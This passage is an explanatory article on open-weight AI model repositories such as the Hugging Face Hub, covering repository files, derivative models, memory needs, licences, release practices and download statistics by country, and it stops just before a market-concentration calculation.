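# Open-weight model repositories: how AI models are released and shared, what it costs, and what it means for safety

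## What is an open-weight model, and what does a public repository do?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. Developers publish these models on public websites, chiefly the Hub run by the American company Hugging Face. Users download the files, run the model on their own machines, modify it, and often publish the modified version. The best-known AI products, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, use closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

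A language model produces text by arithmetic. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model multiplies these lists by large tables of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers in the tables are the weights, also called parameters. They start random, and training adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous body of text until the scores become good predictions. Further training on chosen examples then makes the model answer questions instead of just continuing a passage. The weights, together with a fairly short program that sets the order of the multiplications, determine what the model can do. Anyone who has both can run the model, which is called inference.

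A customer of a closed model sends requests over the internet to the developer's servers and gets answers back, through an app or a paid interface for programmers. According to Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI*, the code and settings usually stay private and a licence strictly governs use. The developer can refuse a request, change the model overnight or withdraw it. It can't do any of this to a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's disk, which works without an internet connection. Many people still use open-weight models through a paid interface so that someone else maintains the hardware. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, gives the weights away and also offers the models through its own cloud service. Users of an open-weight model can leave such a service and run the same model elsewhere.

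### Open weights and open-source AI

Companies often call downloadable models "open source", and mostly they shouldn't. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It rests on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the material that a person would need to make real changes, so the definition also lists what a developer has to supply:

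- the parameters;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information means a full description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and a list of where to get any of the data that is publicly available or for sale. The developer does not have to release the data itself.

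A typical open-weight release supplies only the parameters and enough code to run them, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. If the model is biased, they cannot trace when or where the bias came in. Some developers have still changed models a great deal starting from only the weights, so the Open Source Initiative seems too harsh when it argues that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning".

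Other critics find the definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data programs the model, and that a definition which lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that it wants open-source AI to exist in fields where developers cannot legally share the data. Schneier accepts this reason but would give such partly open models a separate definition. On either view, releasing the weights alone is not enough to make a model open source. Few large language models meet even the laxer definition, but Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, came with its data and code as well as its weights.

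### Inside one repository

A repository holds one model's files, together with a public page and a record of every change. A typical example is the repository for Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025. It contains fifteen files and takes up 16.4 gigabytes (GB).

Five weight files make up nearly all of that. They use the safetensors format, which holds tables of numbers and no program code, and a small index file maps each table to the file that contains it. Software also needs a 728-byte configuration file to assemble the tables into a working model. Qwen's configuration gives the model 36 layers, 4,096 numbers to represent each token, a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and 16 bits to store each weight. A reader can use these figures to check the model's size. One table turns tokens into numbers and another turns numbers back into token scores. Each has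 151,936 × 4,096 entries, so together they hold about 1.24 billion weights. Qwen counts another 6.95 billion weights in the rest of the model. The total is 8.2 billion, which at two bytes each takes up 16.4 GB, the size of the repository.

The tokenizer files contain the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens. They have to match the weights, because a different tokenizer would number the tokens differently and the model would produce nonsense. Another small file sets defaults for generating text, such as how randomly the model picks the next token.

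The model card is the first page a visitor sees. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* says it should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training method and datasets, and its test results. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that uploaders can publish a model without a card. Qwen's card explains at length how to run the model, with useful sample code and recommended settings, but has no section on training data or limitations.

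The card begins with a short block of labels that the Hub turns into tags and search filters. The licence tag gives the terms of use; the uploader picks a common licence from a list or enters "other" and links to a custom text. The base-model tag identifies the model from which this one was derived. Qwen3-8B's page, for example, lists Qwen3-8B-Base, the version that Qwen had trained to continue text but not yet to hold a conversation. When Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning tools, republished that earlier version as *Qwen3 8B Base*, its labels identified Qwen's original as the base model and Apache 2.0 as the licence. Uploaders supply these labels themselves, so the Hub's record of how models are related has gaps wherever an uploader leaves out the base model.

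Qwen's repository also has a version history of 18 commits, or saved changes, each with its author and date. The weight files date from the first upload. The team later edited the card and the tokenizer settings, and added the licence file about three months after the weights. A user can request the files as they stood at a given commit, so that a later edit doesn't change a working product without the user noticing.

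### Four kinds of derivative

Hugging Face's labels distinguish four ways of making one model from another: fine-tune, adapter, quantised version and merge.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data and changes the weights themselves, so the result is as large as the original. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with Qwen3-8B-Base in 2025. According to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*, DeepSeek trained the small Qwen model on chains of reasoning from its own, much larger R1 model. This turned a model that could only continue text into one that works through a problem before it answers.

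An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), uses the product of two thin tables to approximate a large one. Qwen3-8B, for example, contains square tables of 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million weights each. A developer can train one table of 4,096 × 16 and another of 16 × 4,096, multiply them, and add the product to the original table instead of changing all of its weights. That takes 131,072 new weights, less than one per cent of the number in the original table. (The developer chooses the 16; a larger number allows bigger changes.) One small company published an adapter that makes a Qwen3 model chat like a particular person. Because the training data came from that person, the company put the adapter behind gated access, which requires users to accept terms or ask permission before they download it.

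Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in effect rounding it. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, offers a version of Qwen3-8B called *Qwen3-8B-MLX-8bit* that takes up 8.72 GB instead of 16.4 GB. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantised versions in their own repositories and link them to the original model with the base-model tag, so a popular model soon appears on the Hub many times.

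A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. The parent models normally need the same internal layout so that their tables of weights line up. Hugging Face's documentation illustrates the merge tag with two 7-billion-parameter parents, InfinityRP-v1-7B and a model derived from the French company Mistral's 7B model.

People can apply these steps one after another to the same model. A volunteer known as bartowski quantised DeepSeek's fine-tune of Qwen's base model, and LM Studio then featured the result for its users. Somebody who runs that file on a laptop depends on work by three parties, of which only Qwen trained the model from scratch.

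### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold the weights in memory while the model runs, ideally in the fast memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Eight bits make a byte, so the space that the weights take up is

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 GB at 4 bits. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and needs about 753 GB at 8 bits. Running a model also takes some working space. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* adds 20 per cent for this as a rule of thumb.

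| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, weights only | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| The same with 20% working space | 19 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 753 billion parameters, weights only | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| The same with 20% working space | 1,807 GB | 904 GB | 452 GB |

Published parameter counts for the large model differ slightly. The Hub's listing, *GLM-5.2*, gives 753 billion, which matches the number of values in the files. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out that Z.ai's headline figure for this family of models is 744 billion. The difference is about one per cent and does not affect the hardware needed.

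The rule works well in practice. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for serving models, lists a minimum of 893 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight. That fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 GB each and 1,128 GB together. At 16 bits the minimum is 1,786 GB, and the model must be split across several servers. Nvidia has made a version with most of the weights at 4 bits that needs 558 GB, but it runs only on the company's newer Blackwell chips.

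GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. It uses about 39 billion of its weights for any one token. This saves a great deal of computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Long inputs need more memory still, because the model stores data about every token it has processed. For the full input length of a million tokens, vLLM recommends eight processors with 180 GB of memory each.

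Rounding the weights reduces accuracy, though apparently not by much at 8 bits. Neural Magic's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024), the card of an 8-bit version of a model by Meta, reports an average score of 65.90 on a set of standard tests, against 66.47 for the 16-bit original. This is only one small model, tested by the company that made the 8-bit version, and the result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost at 4 bits, where the rounding is much coarser.

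So almost anyone with a recent laptop can run a model of 8 billion parameters. LM Studio's *qwen3-8b* gives 5 GB as the minimum system memory for Qwen3-8B, which only a version of roughly 4 bits could meet. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, in July 2024, the programmer Simon Willison expected Meta's 8-billion-parameter model to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware. He had already run a 70-billion-parameter model on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. He must have used a quantised version, since 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits. Anyone may download larger models, but few people own a machine that can run them. GLM-5.2 needs a data-centre server, which a company or a university can buy or rent. The largest open-weight model as of July 2026, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits its weights take up 1,400 GB, more than the eight H200s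 can hold.

### The Hub's growth, and the other hubs

Hugging Face started in 2016 with a chatbot app for teenagers and later built its business on the tools behind the app. By 2019 its software library let researchers load the language models BERT, from Google, and GPT-2, from OpenAI, with the same few lines of code. The company also hosted the weights for download, a service that grew into the Hub. In 2020 it announced that it would move all model cards into the models' own repositories (the notice is among the forum threads listed with *Tips for Debugging Model Cards*; stas, 2020). In 2022 BigScience, a research workshop that Hugging Face had launched with other groups, published BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters.

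In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), he wrote that the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. The model figure counts uploads, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI development, warns in its methodological note *Hugging Face* that it cannot rule out double counting in the Hub's data, because users download models, fine-tune them and upload them again under new names.

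Other hubs serve narrower or different needs. Alibaba's ModelScope offers much the same service as the Hub, but it operates from within China and mainly serves Chinese developers. GitHub hosts source code and blocks ordinary files above 100 megabytes, so developers tend to put a model's code there and its weights elsewhere. Google's Kaggle began with data-science competitions and now also hosts models, alongside datasets and notebooks that users can run in the browser. Ollama packages each model with its run settings, so a single command can download and start a model such as *qwen3:8b*. Civitai specialises in image generators and the adapters that give them a particular style or subject, and its users choose among them by looking at sample pictures.

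## How are open-weight models released, and what may users do with them?

Before publishing a model on a hub, a developer has to choose which files to upload and the terms of use. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta published on 10 August 2026, is a useful example of the usual order of events because Meta documented most of the steps.

### From trained weights to a public page

The developer first decides which weights to publish, as there is often more than one set. Mistral AI released both the base version of Mistral Large 3 and the version it had trained to follow instructions. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It published Muse Glimmer but kept the larger model, Muse Spark, private for the time being.

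The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes far more with its models, which include the Olmo language models: the training data, the proportions in which it mixed the data, the evaluations, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier stages of training (Ai2, 2026). Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out roughly when a model picked up an ability or a bias, and repeat that stage with different data. These files take up a lot of space, and in August 2026 Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage on the Hub to nearly two petabytes, more than 100,000 times the size of the Qwen3-8B repository.

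*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed files, compares the model with two of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer scored much higher than both on a test of using outside tools (75.5, against 54.2 and 62.5) but lower than Qwen on a test of operating a computer (65.9 against 75.6). Meta also checked for misuse risks, though it inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model.

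The developer then picks a licence and decides whether to gate the repository. Muse Glimmer carries Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence with few conditions. Mixpeek, which sells search tools to developers, reports that Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that Meta released in October 2026, is gated on the Hub. A gate has no effect on the files after the download, but it lets the developer record who downloaded them and makes it harder for those users to claim later that they never saw the terms.

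Gated models accounted for only about 3.6 per cent of downloads in 2025 in a sample of the Hub's most popular models, up from practically none before 2023. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, built the sample from the Hub's download logs for June 2020 to August 2025, taking the 200 most-downloaded models of each week, 2,875 models in all. Trained annotators recorded how each model was made and shared.

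Few people can use the weights until common inference software supports the model. One such program, llama.cpp, runs models on home computers. It needs new code for each new model design and reads weights in its own file format, GGUF. Its maintainers added support for Muse Glimmer on launch day, and older versions cannot load the model. Hugging Face (2026) also announced same-day support in its own software library and in vLLM, so Meta had evidently worked with outside programmers in advance.

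Meta also did some of the conversion itself, publishing two GGUF versions at roughly 4 bits per weight. One is 16.8 GB, for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory, and the other is 19.7 GB, for cards with 32 GB. On average over 15 benchmarks, the smaller version did 1.0 per cent worse than the original and the larger one 0.2 per cent worse. These are Meta's own measurements, but they suggest that rounding to 4 bits can reduce performance only slightly if the developer does it carefully. An optional extra file contains a "drafter", a small model that proposes 16 tokens at a time for the main model to check. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, the drafter raised the speed from 75 to 233 tokens per second.

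Finally, the developer writes the model card and makes the repository public, often on several sites at once. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Muse Spark Open's weights were available from Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and seven other companies offered the model through paid interfaces.

### What developers disclose about training data

Muse Glimmer's model card covers installation and known pitfalls in great detail, but it describes the training data in one sentence, which lists publicly available data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's products and services. Nobody could use that description to rebuild the dataset or check whether it includes a given book or website.

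Popular models increasingly come with little information about their training data. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, 79.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022 went to models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 that share had fallen to 39 per cent (39.8 in the paper's detailed table). Over the same period, the share of downloads that went to models with no training data disclosure rose from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent.

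Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, describe this as a sharp decline in transparency. Someone choosing a popular model does face less transparency, but part of the decline comes from a change in what people download. Up to 2022, about three-quarters of downloads were of small text encoders such as BERT, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting. By 2025 these made up a third, and image generators, which had barely existed on the Hub before, accounted for about a fifth. The figures don't show how much of the decline comes from this shift and how much from changes in what developers disclose about each kind of model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers have more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more valuable, which seems likely.

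The 39 per cent of downloads classed as open source includes those of any model whose developer discloses the training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the full training code, so the share that meets it was probably lower.

A permissive licence does not guarantee disclosure. Mistral Large 3 is released under Apache 2.0, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information on the data for either the base model or the final one. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that half of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla report have a licence the Initiative approves, but adds that this doesn't mean they meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

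### Why a developer cannot take a release back

Developers can delete their own repositories but not other people's copies, which appear quickly. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers the model in files that Unsloth converted. Another account, arpecious, uploaded a model under a new name, *Optime 30B*, with Meta's model card still attached. If Meta deleted its repository, both of these would remain, as would any files people had already downloaded.

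The company Runway removed its repository for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, in August 2024, but other accounts uploaded the model again. Longpre and colleagues list a repository named stable-diffusion-v1-5 as the second most downloaded among models new to the Hub in the following year, with 2.4 per cent of downloads, and an "archive" copy as the fifth, with 1.1 per cent.

A developer cannot correct copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Meta's first GGUF files for Muse Glimmer had a fault in the template that formats a user's request, which could give the model two conflicting settings for how long to reason. Meta replaced the files and asked people to download them again, but anyone who missed the notice still has the faulty version.

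Apache 2.0 describes its grant of rights as perpetual and irrevocable, so a developer who regrets a release can't withdraw those rights from people who follow the license's conditions, but can put stricter terms on the next version. If someone discovers after publication that a model helps with something dangerous, or that its training data included private records, the developer can only warn users and publish a better model. According to Mint, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others can modify the weights and run them on their own.

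### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model, and includes a licence to any patents contributors hold on it. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses, is shorter and requires only that people keep the copyright and licence notice.

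Alibaba's Qwen3 models, Ai2's Olmo models and the two gpt-oss models OpenAI released in August 2025 are all available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Companies can use them in products without paying or asking permission, and can even sell access to them in competition with their developers. Olmo is the most useful of the three to researchers because only Ai2 releases its training data and checkpoints. Researchers can examine and fine-tune the final weights of Qwen3 and gpt-oss, but they can't repeat the training.

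Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, developers may run and fine-tune the model, build products on it, and use it to train smaller models. However, a company that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million in the past twelve months must sign a separate agreement before it offers the model or its "derivative outputs" through a programming interface. A large manufacturer that runs the model for its own staff seems not to need this agreement, but a large software firm whose product sends the model's answers to customers would want legal advice on whether "derivative outputs" covers those answers.

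Mistral AI's licence for Mistral Large 4, also from October 2026, is a modified version of MIT. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, users may train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. The article mentions no revenue threshold, so the rule would apply to start-ups as well as large cloud companies.

| Release | A company | A researcher | A rival |
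|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo (Apache 2.0) | may use, change and sell it | can also study the data and repeat the training | may sell access and copy the training method |
| Qwen3, gpt-oss (Apache 2.0) | may use, change and sell it | can study and fine-tune the weights only | may sell access |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta's licence, gated) | may build products; above $20 million in revenue, needs an agreement to offer it through an interface | can study and fine-tune the weights, and train smaller models on it | may train smaller models on it; above $20 million, needs an agreement to sell access |
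| Mistral Large 4 (modified MIT) | may use and change it commercially | can study and fine-tune the weights | needs a commercial licence to sell access |

Licence terms can differ within one family of models. Muse Glimmer doesn't have the conditions that Meta put on Muse Spark Open. *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a guide from the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, describes developers who released a permissive and a restricted model in the same family on the same day. Users therefore have to check the licence of the exact model they download. Many large models come without special conditions. IntuitionLabs lists the largest Qwen3 models and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 among those under plain Apache 2.0 or MIT licences.

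Earlier restrictions focused more on how people used a model. BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, came with a "Responsible AI License" that let anyone use and modify the weights but banned a list of harmful uses. Stable Diffusion's first licences did the same. Such bans are hard to enforce because a developer can't see what happens on a stranger's computer. Licences with this kind of acceptable-use policy covered 14.5 per cent of downloads in 2023 and 9.7 per cent in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Restrictions on selling access should be easier to enforce, because a company that sells access has to advertise it.

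Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, had both kinds of restriction: very large companies needed a separate licence, and nobody could use the model to train other models, as SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change* recounts. Muse Spark Open drops the ban on training other models. The programmer Simon Willison liked Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 terms even more, calling them a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026).

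Many popular models have no stated licence. These models accounted for 31.2 per cent of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample in 2025, up from 17.3 per cent in the years to 2022. A missing licence doesn't make a model free to use, because wherever copyright applies, the author keeps every right they haven't given away. A careful company therefore has to avoid such a model or write to its uploader.

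### When a derivative changes the licence

A derivative's licence tag doesn't always match the base model's. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on the Hub and compared the licence tags of 320,065 pairs of base model and derivative. The tags differed in 15 per cent of the pairs.

Licence changes mostly went in one direction. The researchers counted how often derivatives switched between each pair of licences in each direction, then looked for the ranking of the 20 most common licences that best fitted these counts. Google's Gemma licence came first, followed by two Llama licences, which means derivatives tend to drop these licences for others. Creative Commons and other open licences came last. About 84 per cent of changes ran down the ranking. This figure only approximates the share of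 derivatives with looser terms than their base, because a non-commercial licence ranks below both MIT and Apache 2.0. Still, derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence went most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have none of Gemma's restrictions.

Whether a modified model can validly carry a different licence depends first on whether the new licence is stricter or looser. Apache 2.0 expressly allows people to put their own terms on their modifications if they keep the original notices. A company can therefore fine-tune Qwen3, which uses Apache 2.0, and publish the result under a stricter licence.

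Releasing a derivative of a restricted model under a permissive licence is much harder to defend. Gemma's terms prohibit certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and require anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. The MIT licence lets recipients use the material "without limitation". Someone who fine-tunes Gemma and labels the result MIT is offering rights that Google never gave them, and people generally can't license what they don't own. Mistral AI's research licence is explicit that people who receive a copy of a Mistral model get their rights directly from Mistral, under Mistral's agreement, whoever sent them the file. On this view, an MIT tag covers only what the fine-tuner added. An adapter at least keeps that addition in a separate file, although some licences define derivatives broadly enough to include it. A full fine-tune mixes the addition with the original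 model in every weight.

The best argument for the relicensed copy is that copyright may not protect weights, because an automatic process produces them and no person wrote them. Lawyers disagree about this. If weights have no copyright, a licence works only as a contract between the developer and the people who accepted it. The fine-tuner who accepted Gemma's terms would then have broken them, but a stranger who later downloaded the "MIT" version might not be bound by them. A business would be unwise to rely on that. It is safer to follow the base-model tags back to the original and obey the strictest terms along the way.

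Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued, but carelessness could explain much of the pattern just as well. About 30 per cent of the derivatives' model cards contain a phrase that marks automatically generated text, and an uploader who didn't write the card may not have given the licence tag much thought. The study covers only the tags, so it can't show how many uploaders knew they were breaking the original terms.

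### Developers that move between open and closed

Developers can change their release terms from one model to the next, and Meta has changed course twice in 2026. Its Llama models had made it the best-known American supporter of open weights. In April it launched Muse Spark, which was at first available almost only in Meta's own products (Fortune, 2026). In August it released Muse Glimmer, along with an essay in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needs open models to compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta also said it planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026).

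On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and that it runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers. Each computer has at most 512 GB of memory, so the two can hold the weights at 8 bits per parameter but not at 16. Mixpeek describes Muse Spark Open as a separate version and lists the model behind Meta's paid interface as still closed.

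Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power applied just as much in April, when Meta launched a closed model, as in August, so competition probably explains the timing better. A company behind the leaders can win over developers by giving models away, and the $20 million rule keeps large cloud companies from taking the income. Neither motive commits Meta to releasing its next model openly.

Mistral AI has been switching between licences for longer. In 2024 it released Codestral, a model for writing code, under a licence that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. Mistral AI explained that other companies were building profitable products on its models and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success". It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) announced the same licence for a smaller model in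 March. By July the company was using a "Modified MIT license" for Mistral Medium 3.5, according to the model card recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, first appeared on 6 October 2026 as a preview through the company's paid interface. Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month and, as news.at reports, put them on Hugging Face on 29 October. Releasing a preview first gives a developer a few weeks to fix or withdraw the model while customers can get it only from the developer. Customers also have to trust the developer to release the weights later. Mistral did so, but on stricter terms than for Large 3. A company that sells access to Large 3 can continue indefinitely under Apache 2.0, but it needs a contract with Mistral before it can offer Large 4.

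## Who contributes the models, and which ones are used?

Only the people who run a downloaded model know how often they run it, so researchers mostly measure the popularity of open-weight models by counting downloads from the Hub. They count these downloads in different ways, which is why published estimates of China's share range from 17 to 56 per cent.

### What a download measures

The Hub records a download only when software requests certain designated files from a repository, such as the configuration file, according to Friedman in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Fetching all five weight files of Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't add five downloads. The count also includes requests only for information about a file, so a program that checks whether its saved copy is current can add a download without transferring any weights.

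Much of this traffic is automated. Programmers often set up tests that run whenever they change their code, and a test that downloads a model adds to that model's count each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, whose tests fetch OPT-125M, a tiny language model from Meta that hardly anyone uses for anything else. The most extreme case seems to be all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text encoder used for search, which had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026 but only 5,156 likes, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Some of those downloads come from real use, since a search service may download the encoder again whenever it starts a new server. Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, now fetch models from the Hub as well.

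Download counts understate large deployments, because a company that copies a model to its own servers once and then serves millions of customers with it adds only one download. Cloud providers also keep their own copies. The Hub's figures exclude downloads from ModelScope, so they miss much of the use of Chinese models inside China. Overall, the counts favour small models that are loaded in tests over large ones that run in data centres.

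### Two ways of counting

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to remove many repeat downloads, counting at most one per user, per model, per day. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

In their main analysis, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. This rule excludes test traffic to old models, but it also excludes real use of them, and many products still run on encoders from 2022 or earlier. In the later version of the paper, they also tried a six-month limit and no limit. The broad trends held in both cases, though without a limit old encoders such as BERT accounted for much more of the total.

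A download of LM Studio's quantised copy of a DeepSeek model could be credited to either company. In the paper's ranking of countries and developers, the researchers credit the uploader. For some charts, they instead trace each model back through its listed parents and credit the developer of the original model. If a model has several parents, they follow the first on the list, and if it has none on record, they credit the uploader. The choice of method can greatly change a country's position. Germany has 0.4 per cent of recent downloads in the ranking but is a prominent contributor in those charts, probably because CompVis, a research group in Munich, published the original Stable Diffusion.

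*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers a much smaller set of about 1,500 language models that well-known developers have released since ChatGPT. It leaves out text encoders and image generators, and uses the Hub's raw counts, including repeats. For the period up to July 2025, Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for six organisations (Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft), and they removed suspicious spikes. Since then they have collected daily figures for every organisation and left the spikes in. Some of the growth they report after mid-2025 may come from this change of method.

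Lambert also runs the ATOM Project, which argues for more investment in American open models. A Chinese lead supports that argument, but researchers with different data and methods also find one.

### Which countries and companies lead

Until late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Their share then fell sharply, first because thousands of people began adapting Stable Diffusion and later because Chinese developers released strong language models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations received 17.1 per cent of downloads, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones, 3.6 for British, 3.4 for Indian and 1.0 for French. More than half of the downloads were of models from uploaders not tied to a single country, with 33.8 per cent from unaffiliated users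 and 23.8 per cent from international or online groups.

Lambert and Brand find a much wider gap. From November 2023 to March 2026, the Chinese models they track had 1.15 billion downloads, the American ones 723 million and the European ones 163 million. These add up to 2.04 billion, but they also give a figure of more than 3 billion for the same period without explaining the difference. Europe led at first, entirely because of two early Mistral models. The United States took the lead with Meta's Llama 3, and China passed it in the summer of 2025.

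Most of China's lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million of the Chinese downloads, compared with 476 million for Meta's Llama. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

The two studies rank the Chinese companies differently. Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6 per cent of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6 per cent, but in Lambert and Brand's data Qwen is several times larger than DeepSeek. Qwen publishes many small models, which automated software downloads repeatedly, so removing repeats probably lowers its share more than DeepSeek's. The one-year rule also excludes older Qwen models that people still use, and Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before most of Qwen's recent growth. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

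Hugging Face's newer figures also put Qwen far ahead. *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives Qwen 2.045 billion downloads for the year to date, nearly five times the 418 million that Fortune (2026) reported for Google. Fortune's figure for Meta was 227 million. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, which The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared with Hugging Face's count. Alibaba's figure is almost 50% higher and may include downloads from its own repository, ModelScope.

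### Why China's share is 17, 41 or 56 per cent

In its spring report on the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41 per cent. This is the third figure from the same website, and all three are defensible.

| Count | Models | Period | Uploaders without a country | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | all kinds, created within the year | August 2024 to August 2025 | included as separate groups | 17.1% |
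| Hugging Face, spring report | unclear | 2025 | unclear | 41% |
| Lambert and Brand | about 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | left out | 56% |

The treatment of uploaders without a country probably explains most of the gap between China's 17.1 per cent share of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' ranking and the 41 per cent reported by Hugging Face. Those uploaders account for 57.6 per cent of downloads in the ranking. Without them, China's share rises to 40 per cent and the American share to 37 per cent. Hugging Face doesn't explain how it calculated its figure, but it must have either left those uploaders out or credited many of their uploads to the developers of the base models. Otherwise, less than 2 per cent of downloads would be left for the United States and everyone else.

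Lambert and Brand also leave out uploaders without a country, as well as encoders and image generators, many of which are American or European. Their data run seven months longer, through a period when Qwen was growing quickly, and include the repeated requests that favour small models. All of these probably raise China's share. In the last twelve months of their data, China had about 1,053 million of 1,697 million new downloads, or 62 per cent.

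A fourth estimate, from *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025), falls in between. It counts only downloads made in 2025 and within a year of the model's release.

The 56 per cent figure is the most relevant one for judging whose language models developers now choose. The 17.1 per cent figure covers every kind of model, but only those that Chinese organisations upload themselves, so it leaves out Chinese models that people download from someone else's repository.

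### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It is the sum of the squared shares of everyone in the market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 1/n when n suppliers have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight than they would have in a plain sum. The calculation for Lambert and Brand's regional totals is as follows, with downloads in millions.

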